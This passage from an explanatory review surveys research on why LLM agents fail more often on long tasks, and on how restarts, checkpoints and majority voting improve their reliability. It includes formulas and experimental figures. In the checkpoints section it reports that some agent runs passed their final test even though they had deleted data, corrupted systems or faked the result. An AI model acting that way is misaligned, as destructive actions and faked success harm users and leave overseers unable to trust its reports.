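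| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09 to 1.45) | 1.36 (1.17 to 1.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12 to 1.73) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02 to 1.52) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 1.59 (1.29 to 2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.43 (1.21 to 1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.48 (1.21 to 2.07) |

All five intervals in the older release and three of the five in the newer lie below 2, which points to a rising hazard. In Zhao's main analyses of both releases, no model's interval lies entirely above 2, so METR's repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao adds that failing to detect a falling hazard does not show that there isn't one.

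The result for the newer release changes when tasks with timed and estimated human durations are analysed separately. Using all pairs of runs on the full set of tasks, nine of the ten frontier models have intervals that point to a rising hazard. On only the tasks for which METR timed people, none of the ten does, and on only the tasks with estimated times, none of the six models with enough data does. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also move towards a constant hazard. Across all models with enough data, the median of 1/k is 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones. Part of the effect may therefore come from combining two kinds of task, though Zhao did not establish the cause. The comparison of different batches in the older release did not separate timed from estimated tasks either. Using all pairs of runs on timed tasks in that release,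 the results for three of the five models still point to a rising hazard.

#### The assumptions behind the estimates

The method assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. This is doubtful for METR's suite, which combines three collections of quite different tasks. Limiting the analysis to the HCAST collection left the main result unchanged, but long HCAST tasks may still be harder per minute than short ones.

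It also assumes that the success curve is log-logistic. Fithian and Nguyen found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which is evidence against this assumption, but their finding matters less for the strongest models because it barely changes their curves. When Zhao dropped the assumption, the intervals became so wide that they all included a constant hazard.

Some possible errors would work against Zhao's conclusion. Random mistakes in the human times, for example, would generally push the estimates towards a falling hazard. But runs in different batches might still resemble each other for reasons that the batches don't capture, such as a broken task, and this would push the estimates towards a rising hazard. Zhao also tested many models in many ways without correcting for the number of tests.

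The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao says that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that the author checked the proofs and results. The core formula takes two lines to verify, but other statisticians would need to check the data analysis before anyone relied on it.

Even if the estimates are right, k describes what happens within a task only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. This can't be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the first minute, or contain harder steps, so that difficulty grows faster than human time. An agent with a constant hazard during each task would then produce the same estimates. Experiments that control the steps are needed to tell whether the hazard rises during a task or is higher throughout long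 tasks.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task whose steps are all equally easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. In each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. It needs no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out instructions.

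They began with the success rate that a constant error rate would produce. If the model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

This is Ord's model counted in steps instead of minutes. At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. The gain from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can do. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that horizons can grow exponentially while progress on short tests appears to slow down.

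Models did worse than the formula predicts from their accuracy on the first step. All but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families got the first step right almost every time when they answered without reasoning first. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its tasks by turn 15, which implies an average accuracy below about 95.5% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Carrying a wrong total forward does not fully explain this drop, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

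#### Errors that lead to more errors

A model might be less accurate in later turns because the conversation has grown long, or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were right. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so they are likely to follow a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

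Larger models stay accurate over more turns, but they are no better at handling errors in the record. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the record contained no errors. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of inserted errors grew.

By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewards getting the answer right rather than continuing the text. They also start each turn without the reasoning from earlier turns, so those turns may influence them less. Sinha and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since deleting earlier turns from the record also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't think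 first.

Thinking also lets a model do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers in one turn with 80% accuracy. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, so a model might group them instead of adding them one by one, and the test may not measure strictly serial work.

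Self-conditioning can raise Ord's hazard only in tasks that can survive some mistakes, because the hazard is measured only over runs that have not yet failed. If a single mistake ruins the task, every remaining run is error-free, so the model has no mistakes to condition on and only the effect of length can make the hazard rise. Most real work can probably survive some mistakes. An agent that writes slightly wrong code may still recover, but each flaw it leaves behind makes the next one more likely, until one of them is fatal.

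### An accuracy cliff

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the length effect was clearest in models that answered without thinking. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models had to repeat one operation many times without tools. The simplest task was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were to add two long numbers and to multiply strings of matrices from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position in it was correct.

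For most combinations of model, task and length, they tested about 100 problems. Success stayed near 100% up to a certain length and then dropped quickly, a pattern they call an accuracy cliff. The length at which success reached 50% ranged from 7 to 344 positions. A constant error rate, which would give an exponential decline, fit the results poorly for all 19 combinations of model and task.

Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because they would make the decline slower than exponential, and it was faster. In Hou and colleagues' formula, adding one position to the problem multiplies the error rate at every position by a factor between 1.003 and 1.10. At a factor of 1.01, the error rate per position is 2.7 times as high in a 100-position problem as in a one-position problem. Three other curves fit about as well. The best on 14 of the 19 combinations was a Weibull curve, whose shape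 parameter must be above 1 for it to fall faster than exponentially.

The experiment has a milder form of the weakness in METR's data, so it does not settle whether the hazard rises. Hou and colleagues compared short problems with long ones and did not track where in the answer the mistakes fell. The model receives the whole problem, along with nine others in the same prompt, before it starts. A long problem could raise the error rate equally at every position, including the first, and produce the same success curve as a model that becomes less accurate as it goes along.

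Their results rule out the simple explanation that every position carries a fixed risk of failure regardless of the problem's length. When they divided the matrix task into two parts and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each part separately, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136. If the risk per position were fixed, dividing the task would have made no difference.

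### Which part of a step fails

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) recorded what kinds of errors occurred at each step of a long task. Qwen3-8B, a small model answering without thinking, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it received a record with a four-character code and two numbers. It had to count the records so far, copy the code, and add the numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report that instead. Serval ran the task 20 times and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

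The hazard changed differently in each part of the task. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data could not rule out a moderate rise. Its hazard for recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. If Serval had scored each step only as right or wrong, these three patterns would have appeared as one gently rising curve.

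Much of the rise in the second half came from later steps being harder, so it does not show that the model was getting worse. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed the repeat about as often in the first half (7 of 120) as in the second (4 of 100). But codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could be repeated only late in the task, and the model missed 28 of 160 of those. It also reported new codes as repeats once in the first half and 39 times in the second, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with. Differences in difficulty can therefore distort comparisons between the steps of a single task, as they do comparisons between tasks.

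Serval also inserted an error in 20 runs by adding 10 to the model's count at around step 100. All 20 runs carried the wrong number forward. When a message before each step stated the true count, all 20 returned to it within two steps. Unlike the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, the inserted error did not make the model worse at counting. The model kept adding 1 correctly, but to a wrong number, so the effect on the final result was just as bad.

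Irrelevant text disrupted the count more than the passage of time did. When Serval put a block of unrelated text before each step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. An agent working on a real task constantly receives such text, including search results and error messages, so a hazard that stays constant in an experiment without it may not stay constant in use. A single correction did not reliably fix the count. In a shorter test with the same unrelated text, Serval stated the true count once, right after the model's first counting error. Of the 15 runs that went wrong, 5 never returned to the true count, and 4 returned to it but later went wrong again.

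After step 173, the hazard for recognizing repeats decreased with model size, from 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. The largest model also seemed to fail in a different way. Of its 20 runs, 5 went wrong within 25 steps and 6 never went wrong. The statistical evidence for this pattern is fairly weak, but if it is real, runs of the same task by the same model can differ enough to make the average hazard appear to fall.

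### Closer to real agents

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a serial task that allows no shortcuts. The model had to compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code, by calling a tool for each operation and carrying four large numbers from one call to the next. A correct answer takes 196 calls, and one wrong digit anywhere makes the answer wrong.

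On the service where the method worked, 34 runs produced an answer and 21 of those answers were correct, which corresponds to about one error per 400 calls. Another 71 runs on the same service never produced an answer, and nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls. Counting them would make the hazard look much higher at the start than later. But the 71 include abandoned development runs and several different server setups, so the higher early hazard may again come from mixing runs that were likely to fail from the start with runs that were not.

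Some failures depended on the position in the task. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of 64, and none of the successful runs did this. A smooth curve such as the Weibull can't represent a hazard concentrated at one place.

Pai and Xian also found that the model's success rate collapsed when they removed its earlier reasoning from the record between calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages did not help, and the model then usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. This need for past reasoning seems to conflict with the idea that thinking models avoid self-conditioning because they don't see their past reasoning, but the tasks differ. The running total in the addition task was visible in the model's previous answer, while the MD5 task requires the model to keep track of several numbers and its place in the procedure.

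*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied agents using ordinary tools. It compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which removes differences between tasks, and measured how far each run strayed from the tool calls that successful runs had in common. Failed runs looked no different from successful ones during the first half, but diverged from them in the second. After a call that strayed, the chance that the next call would also stray was 22.7 percentage points higher, more than twice the usual rate.

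Lee interprets this as one wrong call causing the next. It could also happen if a misunderstanding in some runs produces several wrong calls, none of which causes the others. Observing runs can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody chose at random which runs would stray. Deliberately inserting errors, as Sinha et al. and Serval did, avoids this problem.

Most of these experiments used models released in 2025 or small open ones. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests newer systems on writing code for working 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage sequences as on short ones, and so did Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. Astra's scores declined much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the decline depends partly on the software around the model. Late-2026 models still do worse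 on longer sequences, but the benchmark does not test whether seeing their own mistakes leads them to make more.

### An experiment that could decide

Zhao proposes observing the same tasks at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length and errors inserted into some runs. Suppose an agent completes the first half of a task in 80% of runs. If the hazard is constant, it should complete the whole task in 64% of runs, because the second half carries the same risk as the first. If the hazard rises (k = 2), it should complete the whole task in 41% of runs, and if the hazard falls (k = 0.5), in 73%. Differences between tasks can't affect this comparison because it is made within one task.

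For a single task, 100 runs at each length would be enough to distinguish 64% from 41%, but not from 73%. METR typically runs each task about eight times, so an experiment of this kind would have to combine results from many tasks or run a few tasks far more often.

The results of Hou and colleagues suggest a further condition, in which researchers could give some agents only the first half of the task and others the whole task, then check everyone's work at the halfway point. If the agents with the whole task have made more mistakes by then, the length of the task is harming them from the start. If both groups have done equally well but the second half goes worse than the first, the hazard is rising as they work. Serval's ledger shows why the steps in the two halves would also need to be equally difficult, including in how much they depend on earlier steps.

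Finally, researchers would choose runs at random at the halfway point and insert a mistake into them. If the agent then makes new mistakes more often in these runs than in the others, earlier errors are causing later ones. If it only carries the inserted mistake forward, it is still working reliably from a wrong starting point. If it finds and repairs the mistake, one failed step does not make the whole task fail, and Ord's half-life model, which multiplies the steps' chances of success, overstates how fast success declines.

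## Restarts, checkpoints and voting

In Kwa's model one slow step can take most of an agent's time, and in Ord's model one failed step makes the whole task fail. Both assume that the agent gets no help, but developers can surround an agent with software that abandons slow attempts, saves finished work or asks the same question several times. Any of these can make the work a long task requires grow roughly in proportion to its number of steps, but only under conditions that real tasks often don't meet.

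### Restarts

Suppose an agent's time on a step has tail exponent a = 0.5, so its mean time is infinite. Suppose also that the agent restarts whenever an attempt reaches a cutoff of c minutes, and that each new attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution.

An attempt finishes before the cutoff with probability 1 − 1/√c. Its average length, counting abandoned attempts as c minutes, is

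1 + ∫₁ᶜ x^(−1/2) dx = 2√c − 1.

The agent makes 1/(1 − 1/√c) attempts on average, so its expected time for the step is

(2√c − 1) / (1 − 1/√c).

The expected time is lowest when √c = 1 + 1/√2, which gives a cutoff of about 2.9 minutes and an expected time of 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8 minutes. Each attempt has a 41% chance of finishing, and the agent makes 2.4 attempts on average. A task of 100 steps takes just under ten hours, compared with a median of 24 days without restarts.

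The cutoff doesn't have to be exact. The expected time is 7.8 minutes with a 10-minute cutoff and 21 minutes with a 100-minute cutoff. Any cutoff above one minute makes the mean finite, so an agent that can restart has no ability threshold in this model. Without restarts, an agent with one approach and α = 0.25 would typically take more than 800 years on the slowest of 100 steps, but with the best cutoff it averages about 11 minutes per step. Agents well above the threshold gain little from restarting. At a = 2, the best cutoff lowers the mean from 2 minutes to 1.87.

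Restarts help under a power law because an attempt that has already run for a long time is unlikely to finish in the next minute. Under an exponential distribution, that chance never changes, so restarting makes no difference. If every attempt needs the same amount of work, restarting discards the work already done. Jain and Vedam (2026) prove in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that no restart cutoff is best for every distribution. For example, if every attempt needs exactly one more model call than the cutoff allows, an agent that restarts at the cutoff never succeeds, even though one more call would always have been enough.

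They also give the chance of success when the total budget is limited. If the budget covers q full attempts of length c with r minutes left over, and F(x) is the chance that an attempt finishes within x minutes, the agent succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − F(c))^q × (1 − F(r)).

With a = 0.5 and a budget of 100 minutes, a single uninterrupted attempt has a one in ten chance of failing, while the chance that ten 10-minute attempts all fail is one in 100,000.

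#### When nobody knows the distribution

Choosing the best cutoff requires knowing how long attempts take. In 1993, the computer scientists Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a schedule that doesn't require this. The lengths of its attempts, in some chosen unit of time, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The schedule repeats all the attempts so far, then adds one twice as long as the longest yet. The first seven attempts include four of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length takes up 4 units in total, and the time stays equally divided as the schedule grows. One of the lengths is always close to the best cutoff and gets an equal share of the time. The total time is therefore roughly what the best cutoff would need, multiplied by the number of different lengths tried so far. Because the lengths double, that number grows only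 logarithmically.

For a = 0.5 and a unit of one minute, the schedule takes 10.6 minutes per step on average, less than twice the optimum. With a unit of 1/64 of a minute (about a second), it takes 37 minutes, because its seven shortest lengths are never long enough to finish a step. The guarantee also covers only expected time, not success within a budget. Jain and Vedam point out that the schedule cannot succeed if the budget runs out before a long enough attempt is reached.

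#### When a new attempt is not a fresh draw

The results so far assume that delays come from bad luck in a single attempt. If each step instead takes the same time at every attempt, because the step itself is easy or hard, an agent with a cutoff of 2.9 minutes will never finish the 59% of steps that need longer. The Luby schedule does finish them, because it eventually allows long enough attempts, but with a unit of one minute, a step that always needs 1,024 minutes takes 11 times that long in total. The tail is as heavy as it was without restarts, apart from a logarithmic factor.

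The same problem arises when attempts fail instead of running slowly. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the agent needs an average of 1.07 attempts to complete an easy 100-minute task and about 1,000 to complete a hard one. Its overall success rate of 47% would suggest about two attempts per task, so the average success rate is a very poor guide to how many retries the agent will need.

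Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, prove a general version of this. If attempts share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than the formula for independent attempts gives. At an average success rate of 50%, that formula gives a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The true chance is 83% if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks, and 50% if the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Their tests use simulated and controlled traces, but the proof doesn't depend on them. An agent's runs on the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail, so retries on those tasks should help much less than the independent formula predicts.

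A failed attempt can also make the next one worse if it stays in the agent's context (the text the agent reads before it answers). *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this as a higher error rate on the next attempt. Under the paper's assumptions, restarting with a clean context always does better. The higher error rate fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured.

Clearing an agent's context doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. If an agent sends a payment and receives no reply, it might pay twice by retrying or leave the bill unpaid by giving up. One safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once, but an agent may not use the key even when it is available. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the correct key after a call times out. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI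 model, did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it described that key as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly all 40 times.

#### Restarts in coding agents

Some developers use a monitor that watches a run and restarts it if it seems likely to fail. Jain and Vedam show that a monitor's accuracy doesn't determine whether restarting helps. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs would fail and 50 would succeed, and that the monitor classifies 90% of each group correctly. It stops 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If none of the replacement runs succeed in the time left, the restarts lose 5 successes. If 80% of them succeed, the 50 restarts produce 40 successes, for a net gain of 35.

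Their own experiments used 194 runs on 19 selected issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. For one model, restarting after 16 calls seemed to raise the success rate by 2.29 percentage points, but the entire gain came from one failed run on one issue, and later tests on new issues did not reproduce it. For a second model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42.29 points. Nineteen issues are too few to support broad conclusions about coding, but a loss this large suggests that many of the abandoned runs were making progress and needed more time.

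Keeping some of the work from an abandoned attempt can help where restarting from scratch doesn't. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, resolved 66.6% of coding issues without restarts and 66.8% when a monitor triggered restarts from scratch. The rate rose to 71.8% when the restarted model could also see the abandoned attempt's edits and choose whether to use them. It didn't see the old conversation, so it could reuse the code without reading the reasoning behind it.

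*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a version that resets both the files and the conversation and passes on only a written record of past failures. On the tasks with the most restarts, this record grows to a few hundred lines. Because the record carries over, the attempts are not independent draws. This helps if the agent learns from the record, but hurts if the record has the same effect as a context full of mistakes.

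### Checkpoints

Restarting works much better when the agent repeats only the step that went wrong. In the slow-step example with a = 0.5, an agent that has to restart the whole 100-step task takes about 42,000 minutes on average, even with the best cutoff for the task as a whole. If it can restart only the current step and keep the finished ones, it takes 583 minutes on average. A checkpoint makes this possible by saving a verified state from which the agent can resume.

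Checkpoints make an even larger difference to steps that fail. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and each fails 1% of the time. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. An agent that starts over each time therefore needs about 23,000 attempts. If it discovers failures only at the end, that is 23 million steps of work. If it stops at the first failure, the expected number is

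(0.99^(−1000) − 1) / 0.01,

or about 2.3 million.

If the agent can instead verify each step and redo it when it fails, it needs an average of 1/0.99 tries per step, or about 1,010 tries for 1,000 steps. The work then grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas without checkpoints every 69 extra steps double the expected number of attempts.

Checking every step may not be worthwhile, because checks also take work. With a check after every 10 steps, the agent redoes up to 10 steps after a failure and needs about 1,106 steps in total. With a check after every 100, it needs about 2,730. If a check takes as much work as 10 steps, checking every step brings the total work to about 11,100 steps. The best interval is then about 27 steps, which brings the total to about 1,800.

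#### What the checker misses

These figures assume that the checker catches every error. If it misses 1% of them, an incorrect step gets through about once in 10,000 steps. The chance that all 1,000 steps are right is then

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 90%.

With a checker, the agent's 50% horizon on such tasks is about 6,900 steps, compared with 69 without one. Giving the agent more time doesn't extend the 6,900-step horizon. It grows only if the agent makes fewer errors or the checker misses fewer of them, and halving either rate doubles it.

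False alarms matter much less. If the checker also rejects one correct step in ten, the agent needs about 1,120 tries instead of 1,010, and its overall chance of success hardly changes. A checker for long tasks should therefore be strict, as long as it doesn't reject the same correct step every time.

The arithmetic also assumes that the checker's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, which is doubtful when an agent checks its own work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 runs on software engineering, computer use and science tasks. After its first mistake, an agent often failed to recover and rarely caught the error, so the run continued and still looked correct. Recovery depended on the task and the feedback from its environment, not on the software framework running the agent. This suggests that checkpoints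 work best where something outside the agent, such as a test suite, can check whether a step is right.

In the same work, some runs that passed their final test had deleted data, corrupted systems or faked the result. A checker that looks only at the output would accept those runs. Restoring a saved copy of the files would not undo damage outside those files.

A checkpoint can't help with a step that fails every time, because the agent will keep returning to the same place and failing. It helps only partly when a mistake passes the local test but causes problems later, such as a database design that works until the program grows. The agent then has to go back several checkpoints and redo the work since then.

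### Voting

When no outside test exists, agreement among a model's own answers can sometimes serve as the check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model for several answers to each step and accepted one only when it led every other answer by enough votes. Their system, MAKER, completed more than a million steps in a row without an error.

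#### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes spread over several answers would be easier to beat. Voting stops when one answer leads by m votes.

Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer m votes ahead. If every vote in it is switched, the result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer m votes ahead. The first sequence has m more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^m times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so these are the odds that the right answer wins. Its chance of winning is therefore

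1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m).

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct result by p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of each vote. At 99% accuracy, the odds of a wrong result fall by a factor of 99 each time.

A task of n steps succeeds only if the vote is right on every step. The chance of this is close to e^(−n × ((1 − p)/p)^m). To keep it at or above a target s, the lead must be at least

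m = (ln n − ln(−ln s)) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required lead grows only like ln n, where n is the number of steps, because the chance of an error at each step falls exponentially with the lead, while the number of chances to make one grows in proportion to n. The leads needed for a 90% chance of completing the whole task are as follows.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead for 1,000 steps | Lead for 1 million steps | Lead for 1 billion steps | Average votes per step for 1 million |
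|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% | 23 | 40 | 57 | 200 |

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of m takes about m/(2p − 1) votes, which gives the last column. An accuracy of 60% is enough in principle, but the million-step task then needs about 50 times as many votes as at 99%.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one on every step, though it doesn't need a majority if the wrong answers differ. If there is only one wrong answer and the model gives the right one exactly half the time, voting doesn't help, however large a lead is required. Below 50%, voting makes things worse. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of 3 votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 40 almost never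 does.

The cost rises quickly with the number of steps per call, because two calls are unlikely to agree on every detail of a long answer. At 99% accuracy per step, the cost is about 2.7 times as high with 100 steps per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000. This is the main reason MAKER gives each call a single step.

#### A million moves

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models, asked for the whole solution at once, solved puzzles with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

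In MAKER, each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which the system passes to the next call. No call includes the history of the task, so a long record of earlier steps can't degrade the model's output.

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the accuracy of several models on random steps of the puzzle. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering and that made roughly one error in 1,000 steps. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle with a lead of 2 and a 99.9% chance with a lead of 3. They used 3, which required more than three million calls to the model, and the system made every move correctly.

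The choice of model affected the cost more than raw accuracy did. By the paper's estimates, gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models considered. Some reasoning models would have cost more even with no mistakes and only one vote per step. Under the formula, the total cost grows like n ln n, but the waiting time needs to grow only in proportion to n because the votes for a step can run in parallel.

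#### Discarding suspicious answers

The formula assumes that the votes on a step are independent. If an unusual arrangement of the disks led the model to make the same mistake each time, a wrong move could win the vote. In two trials on the same 10,000 random steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice, which is some evidence of independence. But a million-step task has many more chances to contain an unusual step.

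To reduce this risk, MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. These long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy, but it had more effect on how often errors coincided. When the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than if errors had been independent. Discarding both kinds of answer prevented some of these shared errors.

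A few steps remained difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. This doesn't undermine the result, but it shows that some steps were harder for the model than others, even in a very uniform puzzle.

### When one step is harder than the rest

In the MAKER experiment, the model received the plan and only had to carry it out. A short program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can execute a long series of steps, not whether they can find a solution. That is a reasonable aim, but the experiment covers only part of what makes real work hard. The researchers also had agents vote on how to divide a problem, using multiplication of large numbers, and describe the preliminary results as promising.

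A second objection is that the moves in the Towers of Hanoi are all much alike. The formula for the voting lead uses one accuracy p for all steps, but success depends on the accuracy on the worst step. If a task has 999,999 easy steps and one on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer, the model will nearly always fail the task, whatever the lead.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping forward. With 13 checkers of each color, the solution takes 195 moves. They also supplied the best strategy, so their experiment tests execution too.

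On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step, which voting can easily correct. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. When it erred, it usually chose a legal move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, for example by leaving out one red checker from a long row. Because it tended to make the same mistake each time, more votes did not help.

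Working on each step in isolation made these mistakes irreversible. The next call received only the wrong position, with no record that could reveal the missing checker. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

A long history usually hurts GPT-5.2's performance, but starting it at a hard step with no history can also cause mistakes. With 15 checkers of each color, it got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

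#### Looking ahead

Their method, LEAD, uses this effect. It first prompts the model for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the votes agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight steps, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made. It then compares the remaining sequences' answers for the current step and keeps sampling until one answer leads by three votes.

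With 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of 50 runs using LEAD, while solving steps in isolation failed with more than 11. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 16 and in 80% of runs with 17. Removing parts of the method lowered o4-mini's success with 13 checkers. It fell to 28% when the model no longer looked beyond the current step, and to zero when LEAD no longer combined sequences from different starting positions.

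The improvement required many more tokens. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, isolated steps used about 460,000 tokens per solution, simple voting used 1.5 million and LEAD used 7 million. LEAD can still fail when all the first votes agree on the same mistake, because it then never looks ahead. If a model is wrong 90% of the time on some step, 17 votes will all be wrong about one time in six. For GPT-5.2's longest puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé therefore raised the number of first votes to 70, which sent nearly every hard step to the second stage and used 43.5 million tokens per solution.

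Different models had trouble with different steps, so a vote among several models might catch errors that one model makes consistently, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this. Neither puzzle shows how often such difficult steps occur in ordinary work, where nobody supplies the strategy and a step can be hard for every model.

### Whether splitting a task makes it harder

MAKER's success seems to conflict with an argument based on the Weibull curves. If an agent's hazard falls as it works, the beginning of a task is the riskiest part. Dividing the task among fresh agents would then repeat that part with each new agent.

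For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a Weibull shape of k = 0.7 has a 16% chance of completing a 40-hour task alone. If ten fresh agents each take a 4-hour piece of the task, each has a 69% chance of completing its piece, so all ten would succeed only 2.6% of the time. The single agent is about six times as likely to complete the task.

The calculation is valid only if k describes what happens within a task. For a task that a single agent completes half the time, splitting it into g equal pieces changes the chance that every piece succeeds to

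2^(−g^(1 − k)).

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task in one run, and its failure times follow a Weibull distribution with shape k. If the task is split into ten equal pieces and the hazard resets at the start of each, the chance of completing all ten is 25% at k = 0.7, 50% at k = 1 and 84% at k = 1.6. Splitting hurts if the hazard falls during the task, makes no difference if it is constant, and helps if it rises.

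In the earlier example of hard and easy tasks, each with a constant hazard, ten fresh agents sharing a 100-minute task would succeed 47% of the time, the same as a single agent. The ten pieces of a task are either all easy or all hard, so the agents would complete 93% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. Multiplying the agent's 75% success rate on 10-minute tasks by itself ten times gives only 5%, which wrongly suggests that using fresh agents does harm, because the calculation treats the pieces as if someone had drawn them at random from different tasks.

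Zhao's estimates rest on untested assumptions, but they suggest a constant or rising hazard within tasks, which would make splitting tasks harmless or helpful. Hou and colleagues provide direct evidence that splitting can help, from a matrix task they divided in two.

Splitting can still hurt for other reasons. An agent that has spent an hour learning how a program works has knowledge that a fresh agent would have to rebuild or read from notes, so the hazard really might fall during the task. Checkers Jumping also shows that a model can lose useful context even when each step is short and the current position is supposed to contain everything the model needs.

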